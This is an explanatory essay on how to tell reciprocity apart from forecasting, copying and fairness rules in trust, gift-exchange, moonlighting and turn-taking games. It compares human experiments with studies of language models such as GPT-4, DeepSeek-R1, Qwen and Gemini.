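In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Chengxing Xie, Canyu Chen and colleagues compared the ordinary trust game with Cox's treatment B, where the receiver can't return anything. Each model played 53 invented characters with names, jobs and backgrounds. Their best model was GPT-4, so the results are dated, but later studies borrowed the design.

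GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 when a return was possible and $6.30 when it wasn't (*p* = 0.05). Xie, Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity much as people do. The difference has the same direction as in Cox's experiment but is only a quarter of the size. GPT-4 would apparently have sent about 90 percent of the $6.90 even if no return were possible, because it was either generous or playing generous characters. Smaller models such as Llama-2-13B showed no such difference.

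Even a large difference would have been evidence only that the sender expected the receiver to repay a favour. It would not have been evidence of reciprocity by the sender, who had not yet received a favour to repay.

The same researchers had 16 pairs of GPT-4 characters play for several rounds. In 14 pairs, the share that the receiver returned was generally stable until the last round. The researchers took this as a sign of a stable relationship between trust and reciprocity. However, a receiver that always returned half would produce the same pattern, whatever the sender's reasons.

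Other repeated games are equally hard to interpret. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, simulated agents sent and returned steadily larger amounts over seven rounds. The researchers attribute this to growing trust, but forecasting, repayment and copying would all produce it. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) found much less regularity when ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard each played both sides of a six-round game. The models' reactions to the other player's moves seemed random. The researchers ran these games in late 2023 and January 2024, so this may no longer be true of any current model.

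### Ten rounds with a programmed receiver

When models play both roles, each player's behaviour affects the other's. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, avoided this by using a simple program as the receiver, which always returned nothing, half or all of the tripled money. The sender was a language model told to be helpful, to maximize profit or to seek risk. Before each round, the model saw the average amounts it had sent and received so far.

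Li and colleagues report each model's earnings as a fraction of the most it could have earned. Since a dollar sent loses $1 against the first receiver, gains 50 cents against the second and gains $2 against the third, these fractions reveal roughly how much the models sent per round:

| Sender and instruction | Receiver returns nothing | Receiver returns half | Receiver returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
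| DeepSeek-R1, maximize profit | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini, maximize profit | $0.60 | $4.90 | $5.50 |
| o3-mini, maximize profit | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, be helpful | $0.80 | $9.10 | $8.50 |
| o3-mini, be helpful | $0.80 | $9.40 | $9.40 |

DeepSeek-R1 clearly sent more to receivers that returned more than a third, but the last column suggests that this was not repayment. A receiver that returns everything gains nothing from a larger transfer (in the formula, *g* drops out when *q* = 1), so sending it more does not reward it. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless sent this receiver almost as much as the one that kept half, and the other models in the table sent it at least as much. The prospect of profit is enough to explain the results in both columns.

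This is hardly surprising for a model instructed to maximize profit. The instruction to be helpful is more interesting because it doesn't specify whom to help. Both models in the table almost stopped sending money to the receiver that returned nothing, although that receiver would have gotten $3 for each dollar sent. They evidently weren't trying to help the receiver regardless of the cost to themselves.

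The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 also looks like forecasting. In one case it calculated that sending money is profitable if the receiver returns more than a third, noted that people in experiments often return that much, and decided to send all $10. In another it considered sending a small amount first to "test the waters". It sometimes concluded that it would meet a different receiver in each round, in which case it would have nobody to repay.

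When told to maximize profit, o1-mini and o3-mini often reasoned as if there were only one round and sent nothing. Later they treated the lack of returns as a reason to keep sending nothing, though a receiver who gets nothing has nothing to return. A low transfer can therefore come from a failure to look for evidence, not only from a pessimistic forecast or a lack of gratitude.

### Partners with a reputation

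The most informative study of senders is *Social Priors* (October 2026), by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson. They generated sets of news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar documents about how people use AI assistants. The tasks were the same in every set, but the users' motives differed between sets. They then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, separately on each set, with three training runs per set.

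The "prosocial" models were trained on documents saying that users mostly want to help others, and the "antisocial" models on documents saying that users mostly want to exploit others. The names refer to the users in the documents, but the training also affected the models' own behaviour. For example, the antisocial models scored much higher on tests of manipulative and callous traits.

In the trust game, each model had $10 and chose how much to send to a partner. Some prompts included a record of the partner's ten past exchanges with other participants, or only the first three of them, in which the partner had returned either a lot or very little. Because the partner had never done anything for the model, sending more after a good record was at most indirect reciprocity, which means rewarding somebody for being good to others.

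Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner's decision with a random device that had the same record. The rest of the money still went to the other participant. After ten exchanges, the models sent these average amounts:

| Model | Person, good record | Person, bad record | Device, good record | Device, bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | $6.2 | $3.9 | $5.1 | $3.6 |
| Prosocial | $8.6 | $4.3 | $8.9 | $5.4 |
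| Antisocial | $7.3 | $0.1 | $9.0 | $7.2 |

When the recipient had a good record, the prosocial and antisocial models sent slightly more to the random device than to a person. Nobody can be grateful to such a device, so a good record can evidently lead to large transfers without gratitude.

A simple comparison between person and device isn't enough, however, because a model might prefer dealing with people from the start. GPT-4 did. Xie, Chen and colleagues found that 72 percent of its characters would trust a person who had a 46 percent chance of repaying them, but only 21 percent would take a gamble with the same odds. It is better to ask how much the record matters in each case:

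extra response to a person = (person, good − person, bad) − (device, good − device, bad)

The original Qwen sent about $2.30 more to a person with a good record than to one with a bad record. With the device, the difference was about $1.50, so the extra response to a person was about 80 cents. It was also about 80 cents for the prosocial models. Most of the models' response therefore did not depend on whether a person had chosen the returns.

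For the antisocial models, the extra response was $5.40, almost entirely because they refused to send money to a person with a bad record. This looks like punishment for exploiting others, but the models could also have expected an exploitative person to behave the same way again, while a random device might do better next time. That would explain why they still sent $7.20 to a device that had returned very little.

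Some of the results don't fit any of these explanations. After three bad exchanges the prosocial models sent a person nothing, but after ten they sent $4.30. The original Qwen sent $1.50 to a person with no record and $3.90 to one with a bad record. Neither a sensible forecaster nor somebody who wanted to reward good behaviour would send more after more evidence of exploitation. Perhaps the models were partly copying the amounts earlier senders had sent, though this doesn't explain the zeros after three exchanges.

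The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open model. As with Qwen, the prosocial models sent more to an unfamiliar person than the antisocial models did ($3.40 against $1.10). The antisocial models again sent more to a random device with a bad record than to a person with the same record ($3.50 against $1.50), but the difference was much smaller than with Qwen. The prosocial OLMo models sent that device $6.50, more than the antisocial ones did, whereas with Qwen the antisocial models sent it more. The random-device results for one model may therefore not be typical of others.

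### Do models act on their forecasts?

One way to separate repayment from forecasting is to ask the model how much it expects to get back. If two senders expect the same return and one sends more, the forecast can't explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues asked for these forecasts in separate requests and found that the forecasts often didn't match the transfers.

In one comparison, the partner was a regular user of AI assistants with ten good exchanges. The prosocial and antisocial models both expected to get back about $15 if they sent all $10. A sender maximizing average profit should send everything, but the prosocial models sent $8.60 and the antisocial models only $3.70. In the OLMo experiment, the prosocial models expected slightly less than the antisocial models from an unfamiliar person ($12.60 against $13.20) but still sent three times as much.

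The unexplained part may come from differences in the models' generosity or attitude to risk. The forecast a model gives when asked may also have little effect on how much it decides to send. The unexplained part is not repayment, because the partner had done nothing for any of these models.

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, give some reason to suspect this. They asked three models, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount a person sends. The models then played the sender as 50 different characters. The researchers compared the predicted and actual order of the groups using a correlation that is 1 when the orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. When the models made their predictions in dollars, the median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger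 Llama and 0 for the smaller one.

Putting a model's own predictions into the prompt didn't reliably help. In a test that used predictions about trust instead of dollars, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller Llama, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. So even if a researcher tells the sender what return to expect, the sender may not use the information.

These predictions were about the senders' own behaviour, not about what a partner would return, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of reciprocity. All three models are also old, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons at length before answering may well be more consistent.

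In a second experiment, each model predicted its own transfers over six rounds. The predictions mostly became less accurate for later rounds. The receivers would also be useful for detecting repayment, because a larger transfer did not always bring a larger return. Each receiver returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5, or all the money available if that was less.

Against the $5 receiver, for example, the most profitable whole-dollar transfer is $2, which becomes $6 and brings back $5. Each dollar beyond that costs the sender a dollar and gives the receiver $3. If a model knew the rule and still sent this receiver more than $2, profit could not be the reason. If it also sent less to a receiver that had treated it worse, even when the most profitable transfer was the same, it might be repaying a kindness. The researcher would still have to check for copying, since a sender that repeated the last amount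 returned would also send more to this receiver ($5) than to the next ($3).

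## Exchanges in which each side gives something different

In a trust game, both players deal in dollars, so a researcher always has to check whether one has merely repeated the other's number. When an employer pays a wage and a worker responds with effort, the response can't be a copy of the wage because the two are different things.

### Wages for effort

Economists call this gift exchange when the employer can't enforce hard work, because good pay and extra effort are then both voluntary. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, studied it in a market where buyers offered prices, and sellers who accepted an offer then chose the quality of the good. In labour terms, the buyer is a firm, the price is a wage and the quality is the worker's effort. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*,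 give the payoffs for a later experiment with a similar design:

firm's payoff = (*v* − *w*) × *e*

worker's payoff = *w* − *f* − *c*(*e*)

Here *w* is the wage, *e* the effort and *v* the value of one unit of effort to the firm. The worker pays a fixed cost *f* for taking the job and a further cost *c*(*e*), which is zero at the lowest effort and rises more and more steeply as effort increases. The researchers designed the game so that the firm can't lose money, because they worried that people behave differently when they face losses.

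Suppose *v* is 100, *f* is 20 and effort runs from 0.1 to 1. An effort of 0.5 costs the worker 5 and an effort of 1 costs 15.

| Wage | Effort | Firm gets | Worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 4 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 20 | 35 |
| 60 | 1 | 40 | 25 |

A selfish worker chooses an effort of 0.1 at any wage. A selfish firm foresees this and offers a wage of 20, which some worker will accept because there are more workers than jobs. Offering 60 instead raises the firm's profit only if the worker responds with an effort above 0.2.

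In the 1993 experiment, buyers offered far more than the market-clearing price and expected high quality in return, and on average they got it. Prices were still significantly above *f* after twelve rounds of trading. Buyers might have paid this much out of generosity, or because they feared sellers would reject a low offer. In 1998 Fehr and colleagues tested these explanations with a control in which quality was fixed, so sellers had no way to repay a good price. The same buyers who had paid more than twice *f* now tried to push prices down to it, so they had evidently been paying for quality.

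This shows that buyers expected a good price to bring a good reply, but it is weaker evidence of why sellers gave one. A worker can give more effort for a higher wage without noticing that the firm was kind. In the example, a worker who wants equal payoffs gives the lowest effort at a wage of 20 and an effort between 0.5 and 1 at a wage of 60. Fehr and colleagues also show that a worker who cares about the firm's profit could respond to wages in this way, if the worker cares more about it when better paid.

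The obvious check is to have somebody other than the employer set the wage, as Charness did in 1996 with a random draw in one version and an outsider in another. Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj (2002) report in *Trust, Fear, Reciprocity, and Altruism* that workers contributed somewhat less when the employer had chosen the wage. If workers were grateful for high wages, they should have contributed more when the employer chose them. But resentment of low wages could have pulled the average down, since a worker has nobody to resent when a draw sets the wage.

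Gift exchange doesn't rule out copying by position either, since a worker could respond to the third wage on the employer's list by choosing the third effort level on their own.

### Small gifts in Nottingham

Tagiew and Ignatov (2014), in *Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange-Games*, reanalysed an experiment at the University of Nottingham in which an employer could give each of two workers £1.60 or nothing. Each worker could then give the employer nothing, £1, £2 or £3, paying half the amount the employer received. Workers said in advance what they would do in each situation.

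Fifty-four workers made these choices without seeing what the other worker had done. They gave something in 50 of 108 decisions after receiving the £1.60, and in 22 of 108 after receiving nothing. The gift raised the average return from 23p to 84p, so an employer who gave £1.60 could expect to end up about a pound worse off than one who gave nothing.

A wish for equal payoffs doesn't explain this pattern well. Workers started with £11.10 and employers with £8.30, so a worker who wanted equal payoffs would have given the employer something even after receiving nothing. But workers gave nothing in four out of five such decisions.

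Another 28 workers chose after seeing what the first worker gave. Their choices had no significant relation to whether the employer had given them anything, but they gave more often if the first worker had given £2 or £3. That is conformity, and in this group it left little trace of reciprocity. (The reported significance is probably exaggerated, since each of these workers made 16 related decisions.)

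There is almost no evidence on how language models behave in gift exchange. Affonso included it among his trust games but reports no separate figures for wages or effort, and no other study appears to have tested models on it. His public data should show how much effort each model gave at each wage, though a selfish worker might also work hard if a match lasted several rounds.

### Rewarding and punishing in one game

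A worker who gives little effort for a low wage may be punishing the firm or just saving effort. To see whether players repay harm with harm, a researcher has to make the harmful reply lower the player's own payoff.

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *The Moonlighting Game*, did this with a game named after somebody hired for illegal work who has access to the employer's till. The moonlighter can work or run off with the cash. The employer can pay, or go to court and get both of them into trouble. In the experiment, players A and B each started with 12 talers, worth half a German mark apiece:

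1. A took up to 6 talers from B, or gave up to 6, which the experimenters tripled, or did neither.
2. B gave A up to 18 talers, or spent up to 6 to destroy three times as many of A's, or did neither.

Both kinds of reply cost B money, so a selfish B does nothing, and a selfish A therefore takes 6. The table shows what other rules for B would produce, with A's final money first:

| B's rule | A gave 6, leaving 6 and 30 | A took 6, leaving 18 and 6 |
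|---|---|---|
| Copy the amount | Give 6: 12 and 24 | Spend 6: 0 and 0 |
| Equalise final money | Give 12: 18 and 18 | Spend 6: 0 and 0 |
| Match the good or harm done | Give 18: 24 and 12 | Spend 2: 12 and 4 |

The three rules lead to different replies after a gift, but after a theft a copier and an equaliser punish identically, whatever the amount. If A takes *x* talers, A has 2*x* more than B, and every taler that B spends narrows the gap by two talers. An equaliser therefore spends exactly *x*, the same as a copier.

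Abbink and colleagues ran the game once with each of 60 pairs of students in Bonn. They left out one pair, in which B had responded to a theft by handing over everything. In the remaining pairs, A gave in 42, took in 11 and did neither in 6.

Ten of the 11 victims paid to punish, and they punished larger thefts more. Most punished enough to leave both players with about the same small amount. A players who took money finished with about 5 talers on average. B players rewarded generosity much less reliably than they punished theft. Of the 23 who received the maximum, 11 equalised the payoffs and 7 kept everything. A players who gave money finished with about 12 talers on average, roughly what they would have had by doing nothing.

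In 28 of the pairs, B began by proposing a non-binding agreement. Four of these B players received the maximum and kept it all. All four had proposed a return that would have left A at least as well off as B, so they can't have misunderstood what A was hoping for.

Abbink and colleagues concluded that people feel much more compelled to punish than to repay. But most punishments were the size an equaliser or a copier would choose. Having less than A may have bothered some victims more than the theft did.

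### Taking away the thief

Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj ran the moonlighting game in Amsterdam for *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, and added the two controls that Cox had used with the trust game. Each player started with 10 euros, and A could give up to 10 or take up to 5. In the receiver control, another 30 pairs started with the amounts that 30 A players' choices had produced, but neither player in these pairs had given or taken anything.

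| B's position | B's response | A had chosen | Nobody had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer than at the start of the ordinary game | Gave A money | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Poorer than at the start of the ordinary game | Paid to reduce A's money | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

Repayment of help depended on A's choice. All five B players who received the maximum gift returned between 10 and 20 euros, while none of the five who started with the same amount in the control condition gave anything. This is stronger evidence of positive reciprocity than Cox found in the trust game.

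For harm, the difference was not significant. Three people in the control paid to reduce the money of a richer stranger who had done nothing to them, which supports the suspicion that some apparent punishment comes from a dislike of having less than others. But with only 13 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −20 to 50 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a strong wish to punish theft.

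The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on which kind of reciprocity is stronger, and the control explains only part of the conflict. In the ordinary game, 10 of 11 victims in Bonn punished, but only 5 of 13 in Amsterdam did. The reason for this difference is unclear, because both teams used neutral instructions and in both cities A could take at most half of B's money. Whatever the reason, a test of whether someone repays help poorly predicts whether they repay harm, so researchers would have to test a language model for both.

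Unequal starting sums can also separate the motives. Engelmann and Strobel (2010) studied a game of this kind in *Inequality Aversion and Reciprocity in Moonlighting Games*. For example, if A starts with 6 talers and B with 18, and A takes 3 from B, A still has 6 fewer than B. An equaliser would respond by giving A another 3, but somebody who repays harm with harm would punish A.

### When one favour is worth more than the other

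Matching also becomes ambiguous when the players do each other the same kind of favour but one favour does more good. Suppose Row's help costs Row 1 point and gives Column 3, while Column's help costs Column 1 and gives Row 6. Row's payoff stands first:

| | Column helps | Column doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Row helps** | 5, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row doesn't help** | 6, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but if the players always help each other, Row gets 5 points a round and Column gets only 2, so Column might reasonably question whether it owes Row that much.

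Suppose Row always helps and Column helps in a fraction *q* of rounds. Row then averages 6*q* − 1 points and Column 3 − *q*. There are at least three ways to define an equal return:

| Standard | Condition | How often Column helps | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | *q* = 1 | Always | 5 | 2 |
| Equal benefits | 6*q* = 3 | Half the time | 2 | 2.5 |
| Equal net payoffs | 6*q* − 1 = 3 − *q* | 4/7 of the time | 2.43 | 2.43 |

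The advantage of equal costs is that both players make the same sacrifice, and together they earn 7 points a round. Equal benefits fit the everyday idea that a favour should be repaid with something of the same value, and equal net payoffs leave neither player ahead. But to meet either of these two standards, Column sometimes has to refuse to give up 1 point so that a partner who has just been kind can gain 6, and the players' combined earnings fall below 5 points a round.

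If Column always helps, Row would have to help twice a round to provide equal benefits, or 1.75 times to equalise net payoffs, but it can help only once. A model that always helps as Row and helps half the time as Column could therefore be following the same rule in both roles, which is to provide equal benefits.

Reciprocity requires only that Column's help depends on how Row treats it, so none of the three standards is necessary. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, for instance, players keep no running account. If each expects the other to help, both find helping worthwhile once *s*, the weight they put on reciprocity, exceeds one ninth. How much Column should return is a question about fairness, and Column can follow any of the three standards and still reciprocate. It would fail the test if it helped just as often when Row stopped helping.

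Human experiments with unequal favours do not clearly show which standard people prefer. Favours in the trust game are unequal because the money sent is tripled but the money returned is not. If the sender gives *x*, the receiver must return *x* to equalise costs, 2*x* to equalise net payoffs and 3*x* to equalise benefits. The same amounts apply after a gift in the moonlighting game. In Bonn, nearly half of the B players who had received the maximum gift in that game chose to equalise net payoffs.

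In Nottingham, repaying £1.60 with an equal benefit would have meant giving £1.60, which wasn't an option. Equal net payoffs would have meant giving about £2, and equal costs about £3. In the 50 decisions where workers gave something after a gift, they chose £1 in 21 cases, £2 in 17 and £3 in 12. The most common return, £1, was below all three standards. Both experiments were one-shot games, so they can't show how people balance favours over many rounds.

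The standard of fairness a language model follows affects its score. A Column player that aims for equal benefits might help after half of Row's kind moves and never after an unkind one. Its reciprocity index would be 0.5, the same as for a player that follows tit-for-tat but fails to repay every second favour. Two models with different scores might therefore be equally responsive to kindness and differ only in their standard of fairness.

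The standards would also be hard to tell apart with the numbers in this example. If a model decides at random in each round, a researcher would need almost 400 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of one half from 4/7. Raising the cost of Row's help to 2 points would reduce this to about 40 rounds, because the rate for equal net payoffs would rise to 5/7 while the rate for equal benefits would stay the same.

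### Gemini agents in a market

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) are among the few who have given language models unequal stakes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, they used Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In one, the resource game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. If they all cut their bids by the same factor, they get the same shares for less money.

The other was a version of the Cournot game, a standard model of competition in which firms choose quantities and every extra unit worsens the price for everyone. If an agent chooses quantity *x* and the total is *X*, its payoff is

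*x*(*b* − *X*)

where *b* is its valuation, or how much it gains from each unit before paying the price. When two agents both have a valuation of 15, selfish play leads to 5 units and 25 points each. If each chose 3.75 units, they would get about 28.

In one match, both agents began with a quantity of 5. In round 2, the first agent cut its quantity to 4, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised its partner's by 5. The partner then cut its own quantity, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75. This could be reciprocity or delayed copying.

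In a second, more informative test, Yao and colleagues made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625 in one round and cut it to 2.5 in the next. The agent punished the increase by choosing 5 and forgave the cut by choosing 3.75, whereas a player that copied amounts would have chosen 5.625 and 2.5.

The Gemini agents in the Cournot game may have reciprocated because they were instructed to. The researchers' prompt for cooperative play in the resource game includes advice to match low bids and to punish a partner who exploits the agent. If the Cournot agents received similar advice, their behaviour shows that Gemini can carry out a reciprocal strategy, but not that it would choose one on its own. Cooperation also faded near the end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and there was a completely selfish choice in the last round.

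To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues assume that each agent tries to maximize

own payoff + θ × (partner's estimated payoff) − (γ/2) × (difference between their quantities)²

The two weights roughly separate reciprocity from copying. An agent whose θ rises after kind treatment and falls after unkind treatment is reciprocating, while a high γ makes an agent match its partner's amount. The researchers interpret γ as a concern for fairness, but it compares quantities, and equal quantities bring equal payoffs only if the agents have the same valuation.

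A single choice can't determine both weights, θ and γ, so the same quantity can be interpreted as matching or as punishment. When the agent answered 5.625 with 5, the researchers set θ to zero and calculated that γ was 1, meaning that the agent was moving towards its partner's quantity. Setting γ to zero instead gives a θ of about −0.11, which would mean that the agent was giving up a little of its own payoff to reduce its partner's.

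The researchers then gave the agents different valuations. When the difference was small, the agents still chose symmetric quantities, even though one of them could have earned more in that round with a different quantity. When the difference was large, they essentially played selfishly. The change was sudden, which Yao and colleagues explain as a limit on how much an agent will sacrifice for equality, but they don't say how large the difference was when it occurred.

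Working out the payoffs suggests another explanation. The agent with the higher valuation comes first:

| Valuations | Selfish quantities | Payoffs from selfish play | Payoffs if both choose 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 | 28.1 and 28.1 |
| 16 and 14 | 6 and 4 | 36 and 16 | 31.9 and 24.4 |
| 18 and 12 | 8 and 2 | 64 and 4 | 39.4 and 16.9 |

When the valuations differ by more than about 0.9, the agent with the higher valuation does better under selfish play than it would if both chose 3.75. A selfish agent that thinks ahead would therefore cooperate on equal terms when the difference is small and stop when it is large, even with no concern for fairness.

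The agents also had too little information to judge what a fair return was, because they didn't know each other's valuations. Their written reasoning shows that they assumed their partner's valuations were the same as their own, which would make equal quantities look fair. Eccles and colleagues met a version of this problem when their imitators used their own rewards to judge what was good for a partner.

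Agents with very different valuations can still cooperate, but not by producing equal quantities. With valuations of 18 and 12, each agent could produce half a unit less than its selfish quantity. They would then produce 7.5 and 1.5 units and earn 67.5 and 4.5 points instead of 64 and 4. A reciprocator that knew both valuations could respond to its partner's cut by making a cut too, but an agent that matched its partner's quantity would never reach this arrangement.

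## Taking turns: when repeating the partner's move does harm

If one friend goes along with the other's choice of restaurant this week, the second friend returns the favour by letting the first choose next week. If the second friend instead copied the first friend's move, they would pick the same restaurant again and take a second favour.

### Football or ballet

Economists study this problem with a game that still has the dated name "battle of the sexes". A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, with player 1's payoff first:

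| | Player 2 chooses football | Player 2 chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The players choose at the same time. If they always meet at the football, player 1 gets 10 points a round and player 2 gets 7. If they alternate between football and ballet, each averages 8.5.

Because the players choose simultaneously, an attempt to help the other player can fail. Player 2's choice of football helps player 1 only if player 1 also chooses football. If player 1 has chosen ballet to help player 2, both players get nothing.

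The table shows what happens to players who copy their partner's last move (F is football, B is ballet). The alternator in the last column switches every round, whatever its partner does.

| Round | Two copiers who start together | Two copiers who start apart | Copier (player 1) and alternator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F and F: 10, 7 | F and B: 0, 0 | F and F: 10, 7 |
| 2 | F and F: 10, 7 | B and F: 0, 0 | F and B: 0, 0 |
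| 3 | F and F: 10, 7 | F and B: 0, 0 | B and F: 0, 0 |
| 4 | F and F: 10, 7 | B and F: 0, 0 | F and B: 0, 0 |

If two copiers both start with player 1's favourite option, they repeat it every round and never take turns. If they start with different options, they swap choices every round and never choose the same one. A copier paired with a player that alternates can match it only in round 1, because the copier then repeats the alternator's previous choice, which is always the opposite of its current one.

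Reciprocators do better once they have chosen the same event. Suppose each player insists on its own favourite until the partner accepts it, and then gives way once. If both choose football, player 1's favourite, then player 1 owes a favour and player 2 expects one, so both choose ballet next and they alternate from then on. But if they start at different events, neither has done the other a favour, and both keep insisting. They need another rule to get started, such as choosing at random until their choices match.

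### Coffee with an ex

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied a variation that they called the "battle of the exes". Two people who have separated take their coffee breaks at the same time, in a town with two coffee shops. Both prefer the shop with the better coffee, but if they run into each other, neither enjoys the break. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, give these payoffs:

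| | Player 2 chooses the better shop | Player 2 chooses the worse shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses the better shop** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1 chooses the worse shop** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Here two copiers who start apart take turns perfectly. Each goes where the other has just been, so they swap shops every round and average 2.5 points each. An observer might well admire their fairness, although neither has considered the other's payoff. (If they start at the same shop, they meet there every day and get nothing.)

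Apart from its story, this game is the battle of the sexes with smaller payoffs and one player's labels swapped. If player 1 calls the better shop X and the worse one Y, and player 2 does the reverse, they again need to choose the same letter. Researchers can therefore use the two games together, like the ordinary and relabelled prisoner's dilemmas, to tell copying from turn-taking.

The next table shows what a player would earn in ten rounds if it starts with its favourite and is paired with an alternator that also starts with the player's favourite.

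| Player's rule | Battle of the sexes | Battle of the exes |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 85 | 25 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 10 | 25 |
| Do the opposite of the partner's last move | 85 | 3 |
| Always choose its own favourite | 50 | 15 |

Only the turn-taker does well in both games, but a player that switched every round without looking at its partner's moves would earn the same amounts. To tell the two apart, the partner could choose the same option twice in a row and then resume alternating. Only a player that was following its partner would get back in step.

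### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata and colleagues released the first version of their study in 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published a longer one in 2025. The models they tested are now very old. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they couldn't reason in writing before choosing.

The researchers wrote a program that alternated between the two options because people often settle into this pattern. It started with its partner's favourite "for courtesy". GPT-4, playing as player 1, chose football in all ten rounds. Both chose the same option in five rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85.

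The simplest description of GPT-4's play is that it persisted with its favourite and ignored its partner. If it had been copying its partner's previous move, it would have matched the program's choice only once. It wasn't pursuing its own interests sensibly either, since it got nothing in every even round, when choosing ballet would have earned it 7 points.

Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 failed to alternate because of how the game was presented. They changed the letters and the order of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 still did not alternate. When they gradually changed the payoffs to make the other option better for GPT-4, it switched to that option and kept choosing it.

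When asked to predict the program's next move during the game, GPT-4 was correct from round 5 onwards. When it only watched a game between two other players, it was correct from round 3. It had evidently noticed the pattern but did not use it when choosing its own moves. Models playing the sender in trust games showed a similar gap between their forecasts and the amounts they sent.

In the full results, GPT-4 gave way in six of ten rounds when it was player 1 and the other program always chose ballet, but it never gave way when it was player 2 and the other program always chose football. The two situations have the same payoffs and differ only in their labels. Testing GPT-4 in only one role would therefore have been misleading about how often it gave way in the other.

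### Predicting first, then choosing

Since GPT-4 could predict the alternation, Akata and colleagues had it predict the program's move before choosing its own, a method they called "social chain-of-thought" prompting. GPT-4 then alternated with the program from round 5 on. The two made the same choice in 80 percent of rounds, which works out to 71 points for GPT-4 and 65 for the program.

This looks like a model learning to take turns, but the other matches that Akata and colleagues ran suggest something more limited:

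| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds in which they met | Rounds in which player 1 chose its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Alternating program | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4, predicting first | Alternating program | 80% | 70% |
| Alternating program | GPT-4, predicting first | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-4, predicting first | GPT-4 | 90% | 10% |
| GPT-4, predicting first | GPT-4, predicting first | 100% | 100% |
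| Alternating program | Alternating program | 0% | 50% |

When two copies of GPT-4 each predicted the other's move before choosing, they met at the football every time, so player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70. Paired with ordinary GPT-4, the predicting version gave way in nine rounds out of ten. It seems to go along with whatever its partner is likely to do, alternating with a partner that alternates and giving in to a stubborn one.

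Even prediction did not work reliably. As player 2, the predicting version chose the same option as the alternating program in only 30 percent of rounds, fewer than if it had never changed its choice. The last row of the table shows two programs that each start with the other's preferred option and choose different options in every round.

The researchers then recruited 195 people to play ten rounds of each game with GPT-4, telling them that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent. In the battle of the sexes, people scored significantly more and chose the same option as GPT-4 more often when it predicted their move before choosing its own. They were also more likely to think that they had played with a person. But GPT-4 could have produced these results by yielding more often, and the scores and the rate of matching choices don't establish whether the players took turns.

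### How well people take turns

People do not take turns perfectly either. Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 284 pairs on Mechanical Turk to play the battle of the exes for real money. The worse option paid 1 cent, and the better one paid 2 cents in a 60-round version and 4 cents in a 50-round version. Some pairs chose at the same time without seeing each other's choice. Others steered markers across a screen towards the two options and could change direction when they saw where their partner was heading.

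The pairs who chose simultaneously avoided each other in about 70 percent of rounds, and those who could see each other move did so in 84 percent. People were clearly coordinating, because selfish players who guessed would do much worse. In the equilibrium where both guess, each chooses the better option with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the better and worse payoffs. They would then avoid each other in only 44 percent of rounds when the better option pays 2 cents and 32 percent when it pays 4.

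It is less clear whether the pairs coordinated fairly. Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness by counting how often each player got the better payoff and dividing the smaller number by the larger. A score of 1 means an equal split, and 0 means one player always got the better payoff. Pairs who could see each other move scored 0.69 on average. Pairs who chose simultaneously scored 0.62 when the better option paid 2 cents and 0.51 when it paid 4.

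Two people who tossed coins for 50 rounds would score about 0.74, because chance would give each the better payoff about equally often. The human pairs coordinated better than that but shared less equally. Their scores also tended to form two clusters, so the average may not describe a typical pair. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, some pairs who could see each other move alternated almost perfectly.

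Besides alternating, players in this experiment could follow another fair convention, in which neither ever gives way. The computer chose at random each round whether the better payoff was at the top or the bottom of the screen. If one player always went to the top and the other to the bottom, they would never meet, and over many rounds each would get the better payoff about half the time.

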